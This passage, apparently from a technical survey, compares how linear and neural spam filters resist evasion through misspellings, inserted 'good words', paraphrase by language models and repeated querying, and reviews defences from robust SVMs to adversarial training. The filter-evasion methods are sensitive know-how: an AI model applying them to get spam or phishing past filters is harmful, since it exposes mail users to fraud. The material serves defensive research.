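The network gives "free winner click" a score of 2.5, the same as the six-word linear filter does. But in the network, "free" contributes only when "winner" is also present, so "are you free on Monday" scores −0.5 and passes. The linear filter gives that message 0.7 and wrongly blocks it. The network's use of context also makes the spam easier to disguise. Misspelling either "free" or "winner" lowers the spam's score to −0.5, so the minimum edit count is one, compared with three for the linear filter.

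Another network could have the opposite weakness and strength. Suppose its score is

3 × min(1, free + winner + click) − 0.5.

This network also gives "free winner click" a score of 2.5, but any one of the three words is enough to keep the score at 2.5. Inserting good words has no effect, so the attacker must remove all three spam words, or all ten if the message contains ten interchangeable ones. However, the network also wrongly blocks "are you free on Monday". Nonlinearity can therefore make evasion easier or harder, depending on what the network has learned.

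An attacker who tests one edit at a time would also overestimate the second network's robustness. Removing "free", "winner" or "click" alone leaves the score unchanged, so the attacker can't tell that removing all three would work. A similarly flat score stopped the first attack on the PDF network. Testing edits separately is enough against a linear filter with binary features.

Attacks on neural networks often search over combinations of word changes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm for this. The algorithm keeps 60 altered versions of a text and combines their word replacements to make the next 60, favouring the versions closest to being misclassified. It also adds new replacements, choosing each by its effect on the classifier's output given the changes already made.

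The targets were general text classifiers, not spam filters. In the best case, the genetic algorithm reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier method called BAE reduced it to 27.6%. But the genetic algorithm changed nearly twice as many words, so the lower accuracy may come from the extra edits as well as the better search.

### Text written by language models

When a language model rewrites a whole message, a linear filter may score the new wording higher or lower than the old, as it may with a person's paraphrase. If the model has no information about the filter, there is no particular reason to expect it to choose words that the filter associates with legitimate messages.

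An attacker who can query the filter can try many rewrites of a message and needs only one to pass. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Rewrites of the same message are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real chance would probably be lower. This method works on both linear and neural filters because it requires only the filter's labels.

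The closest experiment in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* tested six neural networks on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails that the language model GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. The researchers obtained the spam by asking the model for examples for educational purposes. Five of the networks classified between 32% and 46% of the emails correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and DistilBERT classified 71% correctly.

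The errors were systematic. Each of the five weaker networks put between 75% and 90% of the emails in the same class, while DistilBERT put 77% in the other. The networks had trained on much older mail, so they may have been responding to differences in style rather than to whether a message was spam. Ahmed and Pourmoafi cite a 2024 study by Eze and Shamir that found AI-generated phishing emails longer and more grammatically regular than earlier human-written ones. Such emails contain less clumsy writing for a filter to use as a clue.

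The GPT-3.5 emails were not rewrites of existing messages, so the experiment measures how well the networks handle an unfamiliar source. Measuring how much rewriting helps a particular spam message evade a filter would require running each filter on both the original and the rewrite. Including a linear baseline in that test would show whether context helps the neural filters recognise an offer after its wording has changed.

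### What makes a comparison fair

The attacker should choose edits separately for each classifier, because reusing the same altered messages favours the classifier less similar to the one they were made for. Edits chosen in advance, without optimisation, can be even less informative. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT on SMS spam and altered a few messages with such edits, replacing characters, adding spaces and appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The model did not classify any of the altered spam as legitimate, but they present the test as a limited check of robustness. In the SMS study, adding spaces reduced the detection rate of a different DistilBERT model from 92.9% to 58.4%.

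The same attack may not be equally strong against both models. Hummel and colleagues also attacked a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-step attack lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 60.2%, while a 20-step attack with the same limit lowered it to 32.5%. Against a two-class linear model, one step is enough for the strongest attack of this kind, so a one-step comparison would test the linear model at its worst case but not the network.

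The limits on editing should also be equal, and they should count the words or characters the sender changes. One misspelling removes a single word feature from a linear model but may change several of BERT's word pieces, so equal numbers of changed features would not represent equal effort. The most useful result is the detection rate at each number of edits, because a model may perform well after two edits and badly after ten.

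For a fair comparison, each classifier's threshold should flag the same share of ordinary legitimate mail. In the SMS study, one downloaded BERT model detected 67.9% of the spam with look-alike letters, while a downloaded DistilBERT detected 31.9%. But the BERT model also flagged 13.0% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5% for DistilBERT, so its higher detection rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to label any message as spam. Salman and colleagues' own SVM and BERT are easier to compare because their false-positive rates were almost equal.

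Differences in preprocessing and training can also look like differences between model types. A linear SVM that uses character sequences and Unicode normalisation might withstand edits that defeat one that uses whole words. Salman and colleagues retrained BERT on spam with inserted letters and invisible characters, and its detection of spam with look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 79.7%. When the training set also included look-alike letters, detection reached 99.5%. They did not retrain the SVM in this way, so comparing the retrained BERT with the original SVM would exaggerate the benefit of the neural architecture.

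Automatic measures of similarity don't ensure that altered messages still make the same offer or request, so people should check them. Singh and colleagues illustrate their method with "green grapes are very tasty" becoming "green apples are highly tasty", which is fluent but is about a different fruit. In a phishing email, a similar replacement could change the name of the bank or the action the recipient has to take.

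Even with all these controls, the minimum edit count would be exact for a linear classifier with binary word features and independent edits, while a successful attack on a neural network would give only an upper limit on its minimum. If the linear classifier's minimum is four edits and the best known attack on the network needs six, an undiscovered attack on the network may still need only three.

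## Training linear classifiers to resist word changes

Ordinary SVM training fits the weights to messages as they arrived. A defender who expects a certain kind of edit can account for it in training by changing the loss, restricting the weights, choosing different features or adding altered messages. Each of these defences protects against only some edits, and most reduce accuracy or increase computing time.

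### Planning for deleted words

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained an SVM to withstand an attacker who deletes up to K features from each message. Deleting a feature sets its entry to zero, as misspelling a word usually does.

Word j contributes y wⱼxⱼ to the correct side of the decision, and deleting it removes that contribution. The contributions simply add up, so the attacker does most damage by deleting the K largest. If S is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

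max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + S).

In the six-word filter, the words of "free winner click" contribute 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. With K = 2, S is the sum of the two largest contributions, 2.2. Subtracting it lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.7. Ordinary training assigns this message no loss. Increasing the weight of "click", the one word left, reduces the new loss, so training spreads weight over more of the message. An L1 version of the robust hinge loss would subtract twice the largest weight, or 2.4, as if the attacker could delete "free" twice.

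Training would be slow if it had to try every set of K words. Globerson and Roweis avoid this by rewriting S as the smallest value, over all z ≥ 0, of

Kz + Σ max(0, y wⱼxⱼ − z).

In the example, z = 1 gives 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. Training then becomes a quadratic program, as in an ordinary SVM, but with an extra variable for each feature of each message. They considered this feasible for about a thousand messages and a thousand features. Somewhat larger problems are feasible with text, because only the words present in a message need a variable.

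The solution resembles the ordinary formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, except that each training message enters the sum with its most useful words partly removed. The removed fractions add up to K for each message.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on the public SpamBase collection, with 4,601 emails and 57 features, and on 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, with 185 features. They trained on 50 emails, tuned the settings on 200 and tested on 300. On SpamBase, the new classifier made fewer errors than a linear SVM even when they deleted no features. They suggest this was because the emails had changed over time or the SVM had overfitted the small training set. On the personal emails, the new classifier did better than the SVM with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, neither did better than assigning every email to the larger class.

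The deletions in these tests were random, as in the experiments with handwritten digits, so the tests don't show how well the classifier works against an attacker who picks the most damaging words. The researchers also tuned K on emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails, which a defender could not do without knowing the attacker's plans. In one digit experiment with 50 random deletions, the best K was only 25, because random deletions do less harm than chosen ones.

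The loss doesn't cover good-word insertion, because it only accounts for deleting words already in the text. A defender could extend it by calculating how much each permitted insertion or deletion would reduce the score, then subtracting the K largest reductions. The resulting loss is still convex, but Globerson and Roweis did not study it.

They considered an attacker who must delete the same K words from every message. This attacker is weaker, but the training problem is harder, because a single choice of words affects the loss on every message. With 185 features and K = 10, there are about 10¹⁶ sets of words to check.

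### Weights that cannot fall below zero

Good-word insertion works only because some words have negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* requires every weight to be at least zero, so with binary features for single words, no inserted word can lower the score. The constant b must then be negative, or the filter would label every message spam.

This is the best a linear filter can do against a sender who may insert any number of known words, provided that legitimate mail stays the same. Take any filter and let N be the total size of its negative weights. After the worst attack, each spam message contains every good word, which together subtract N from its score. Now set the negative weights to zero and lower the constant by N:

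- Each spam message scores exactly what it scored under the worst attack on the old filter.
- Each legitimate message scores the same as before or lower, because its good words had subtracted at most N.

For the six-word filter, N is 2.0, so the constant falls from −0.5 to −2.5. "Free winner click" now scores 0.5 no matter what the sender inserts. However, the lower constant also lets through some undisguised spam, such as "free click", which scores −0.5 although the original filter gave it 1.5.

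Training can enforce the constraint by resetting any negative weight to zero after each step. The paper compares logistic regression with and without the constraint on the TREC 2006 and 2007 collections, using the 10,000 most common words as binary features. The figures are for unmodified mail.

| Collection | Weights | Accuracy | Spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
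| TREC 2006 | Unrestricted | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| TREC 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| TREC 2007 | Unrestricted | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| TREC 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

The seven-word and four-word insertions that defeated the unrestricted filters have no effect on the non-negative ones.

Requiring non-negative weights makes the filters substantially less accurate. About two-thirds of the emails in both collections were spam. If the test sets had the same proportion, the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail on TREC 2006 and 7% on TREC 2007, which few mail services could accept. A higher threshold would block less legitimate mail but let through more spam. The paper suggests running an unrestricted filter normally and switching to the non-negative one when an attack seems to be under way. This would limit the loss of accuracy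 but depends on detecting the attack.

Obfuscation still works, because misspelling a spam word removes its positive weight, and it may even become easier. The original six-word filter required three edits to pass "free winner click", but with non-negative weights and a constant of −2.5, misspelling any one of the three words is enough. Keeping the constant at −0.5 would force the sender to misspell all three, but the filter would then give the legitimate message "free meeting agenda" a score of 0.7 and block it.

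### Where the insertion guarantee fails

Length normalisation breaks the guarantee even though every weight is non-negative. Suppose a message has m different words with a total weight of W, and its features are binary before scaling. After the sender adds k words of zero weight, the score is

W/√(m + k) + b.

Because b is negative, the sender succeeds once k exceeds (W/b)² − m, as in the earlier dilution example, which had only non-negative weights. The constraint also makes padding easier to find, since all the former good words now have zero weight. Unscaled binary features avoid the problem.

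Bigrams create another gap in the guarantee, which then covers text added before or after the message but not words inserted inside it. For example, inserting "and" between "free" and "winner" removes the bigram "free winner" and its positive weight.

The same paper reports a similar failure in a malware experiment, which applied the constraint to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and pads each file to a fixed length. An attacker who appended content to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the non-negative one. Those few files passed the non-negative network because it had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware, and the new content replaced some of the padding. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

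### Choosing words by how hard they make evasion

A defender can also change the vocabulary. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* chooses a fixed number of words to maximise

accuracy + λ × (average minimum edit count),

where λ sets the importance of security. The method starts with no words and adds one at a time. At each step, it trains and attacks a classifier for every word it could add, then keeps the word that gives the highest total. Choosing 100 words from 500 this way means evaluating 45,050 candidate vocabularies, each with several rounds of training.

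The spam experiment used a linear SVM and TREC 2007 emails. The researchers cut a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words to the 500 most informative. In each of five runs, they trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500. They compared their method with ordinary word selection based on accuracy alone. They set λ to 0.5, requiring that detection of unmodified spam fall by no more than 1%. The simulated attacker could change up to 20 words per message and either knew the SVM's weights or trained a surrogate on 500 emails.

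With vocabularies of 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, the two methods did about equally well on unmodified mail. Under attack, the new method detected significantly more spam at each vocabulary size and for both kinds of attacker. But changing 20 words could still get a message past the SVM almost every time, even when the attacker knew which words the filter used but had only a surrogate.

The researchers also tested whether weight evenness could replace the slow simulated attacks. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between evenness and the average minimum edit count, possibly because the edit count depends not only on the weights but also on which words spam messages contain and how far those messages score above the threshold.

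### Substitutes that the filter ignores

The edit count in that method doesn't reflect how easily a sender can find another word with the same meaning. Li and Vorobeychik argue in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that discarding features makes such replacements more effective. Suppose the defender left "complimentary" out of the six-word filter to keep the vocabulary small, and the word would have had a weight of +0.9. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" then lowers the score by 1.2, instead of the 0.3 it would fall if the filter included both words.

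They model this by grouping words into classes of equivalents, such as "money" and "cash", or a word and its misspellings. Swapping one member of a class for another counts as no change in their model, whereas the usual count would be two changes, a removal and an addition. With a fixed limit on the total count, the attacker can therefore evade the filter far more often.

To measure the effect, they trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network with vocabularies of different sizes. The main experiment used between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron emails, with 3,172 emails for training and 2,000 for testing in each of five rounds. The attacker could swap words that differed by up to two letters. Without an attack, the error rate reached its minimum at a certain number of words, and adding more helped little. Under attack, the best number of words was generally higher.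 Errors increased more when the classes of equivalent words were larger.

This is consistent with the feature-selection experiment, which compared vocabularies of the same size. A defender limited to 200 words may do better by choosing them with evasion in mind, but may still be safer with 2,000. That experiment also removed most of the vocabulary before taking security into account, so it may have removed the synonyms a spammer would use.

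Li and Vorobeychik propose giving each class of interchangeable words a single feature, which is on if any word in the class appears. Replacing "free" with "fr3e" or "complimentary" would then not change the classifier's output. On the Enron emails, this often did much better than two earlier game-based methods. On Ling-spam, a smaller collection, it did relatively poorly, although the ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate there. Merging words also discards useful information, since "fr3e" is stronger evidence of spam than "free", and the method protects only against substitutes that the defender has grouped together.

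### Training as a game

The defences described so far fix the attacker's options in advance. Game-based training instead gives the attacker a goal and a penalty for each change, then chooses weights that do well against the attacker's best response. Dalvi and colleagues took an early step in this direction in 2004, but Lowd and Meek criticised their assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

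Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the filter's operator move first. The sender sees the filter and then changes the messages. In the simplest version, the sender replaces x with the x′ that minimises

w·x′ + b + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖₂².

The first part favors a low spam score, and the last part penalizes larger changes. A larger ρ increases this penalty. The best response is x′ = x − w/ρ, which lowers the score by ‖w‖₂²/ρ. With ρ = 4, the six-word filter's score for "free winner click" falls from 2.5 to about 1.4.

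The operator then trains on the changed messages. With the hinge loss, spam must score at least 1 + ‖w‖₂²/ρ before the change, and legitimate mail at most −1 + ‖w‖₂²/ρ. Brückner and Scheffer identify this as an SVM with uneven margins, which keeps spam farther from the boundary than legitimate mail.

Their classifier has no separate constant term. The attack lowers every score by ‖w‖₂²/ρ. If the classifier had a constant that neither the penalty nor the sender affected, the operator could keep the ordinary SVM's word weights and cancel the attack by raising the constant by the same amount.

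In a second version, the sender's loss is log(1 + eˢ), where s is the score. The sender now gains almost nothing by lowering a score that is already well below zero, so legitimate messages hardly change. With ρ = 64, the model's sender made an average of 7.1 additions and 8.7 deletions per spam message and practically none per legitimate message. This fits real mail better, since most legitimate senders don't write with spam filters in mind.

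Brückner and Scheffer tested both versions on four email collections, the largest of which contained 169,612 emails received by a service provider between 2007 and 2010. They drew training sets of 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000 in each collection. They then divided the later emails in each collection into 20 periods and compared the classifiers in each period, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. They scored each classifier by combining the share of spam it caught with the share of its blocked mail that was spam.

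| Game-based method | Significantly better than the SVM | Significantly worse than the SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 54 | 6 |
| Version with the logistic cost | 69 | 6 |

The logistic version was also compared with a worst-case version, which assumes that the sender tries to maximise the filter's loss. The logistic version did better in 48 periods and worse in 9. A model of the sender that is too pessimistic can therefore make a filter worse on real mail. The advantage over the SVM shrank as the training sets grew. On TREC 2007, which covers only a few months, most methods did about equally well.

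The experiment did not include attacks on the trained filters. The later spam had changed for many reasons, including new products and campaigns, so the results show that game-based filters stay more accurate over time, but not how many edits they withstand. The model's sender also changes the vector by fractions of a word and is penalized according to the L2 norm of the change, which fits small changes to many words better than a few inserted words.

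Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, analyse a game in which both sides move at once, so the sender doesn't see the filter first. They give conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. In the 2011 experiment, logistic regression trained for such an equilibrium did about as well as the logistic version of the earlier game, doing worse in 16 periods and better in 14.

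### Training on altered messages

Adversarial training adds altered messages to the training set and repeats the process as the filter changes:

1. Train the filter.
2. Find the permitted edits that lower each spam message's score the most.
3. Add the edited messages to the training set, still labelled spam, and train again.
4. Stop when the attack produces no new messages.

Ranking the words by weight solves the second step exactly for a linear filter with binary word features. If the permitted edits are K deletions and only the worst version of each message counts, the loop ends with the solution to Globerson and Roweis's problem. The advantage of the loop is that the defender can use any attack program, including one that swaps synonyms.

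Li and Vorobeychik used such a loop to train a linear classifier with an L1 penalty. To keep the computation manageable, they grouped the spam into about 100 clusters and attacked one typical message from each. On Enron, Ling-spam and a set of internet advertisements, the resulting classifier had much lower error under attack than an ordinary SVM and both of Brückner and Scheffer's methods. As the simulated attacker became stronger, the trained classifier used more words, even though the L1 penalty favours using few.

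The attackers in these tests were weak, however, because they could send only five or ten queries per message. The word-by-word attack on the Hotmail filters typically needed at least 10,000. A filter that resists ten queries may still fail against a spammer who uses an account on the same service to send many more.

Adversarial training against L2 changes may add nothing. On separable data, giving every example the same L2 budget leaves the hard-margin SVM's boundary unchanged, as long as the budget is smaller than the hard margin. Salehi and Hassibi also prove that gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, eventually converges to this boundary when it trains on the worst-case changes. Ordinary logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges to it too. Convergence is very slow, so filters trained for a realistic time may still have different boundaries. A defender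 who wants protection against word edits has to generate word edits rather than small L2 changes.

Training on a fixed set of altered messages gives narrower protection than the full loop. For example, the retraining tests by Lowd and Meek and by Jorgensen and colleagues did not cover a sender who finds new good words.

More recent evidence on linear text filters is limited. The 2026 SMS study retrained BERT on altered spam but not its SVM. The SVM would probably have gained less, because its preprocessing dropped most altered keywords, so retraining could only have shifted weight to words the attack left intact.

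### Which edits each defence covers

| Defence | Insertion | Deletion or misspelling | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-robust SVM | Not covered | Up to K words per message | Covers the loss of old words but not the effect of good new ones |
| Non-negative weights | Any number of words, if features are binary single words | Not covered | New words can't help the sender, but removing old ones does |
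| Evasion-aware feature selection | Raises the average edit count | Raises the average edit count | Ignores equivalents outside the vocabulary |
| One feature per word class | Not covered | Only misspellings in the class | Only equivalents in the class |
| Game-based training | Approximated by small changes to many features | Approximated in the same way | Approximated in the same way |
| Adversarial training | If the simulated attack includes it | If the simulated attack includes it | If the simulated attack includes it |

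An L-infinity penalty or a cap on the weights limits the effect of each insertion or deletion, and the defender does not have to predict which words the sender will use. The multiple-instance filter defends against insertion but not obfuscation.

Edits that the defender hasn't foreseen can still affect the classifier only by changing its features. An unfamiliar invisible character inside "free" sets the same feature to zero as an ordinary misspelling does, so a deletion-robust SVM treats the two alike. A defence based on a list of known misspellings would miss the invisible character. A complete paraphrase can remove every spam word at once, which is more deletions than any useful value of K allows for.

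The deletion-robust SVM can also be trained with all weights constrained to be non-negative, and the problem is still a quadratic program. With binary single-word features, if a message stays above the threshold after losing its K heaviest words, the sender cannot get it past the filter by misspelling K words and inserting any number of others. If the six-word filter's negative weights are set to zero and its constant stays at −0.5, "free winner click" scores 0.3 after losing "free" and "winner", so the sender has to disguise all three words. But this filter also blocks the legitimate message "free meeting agenda", and neither Globerson and Roweis nor the non-negative study measured on real email how much legitimate mail the combination would block.
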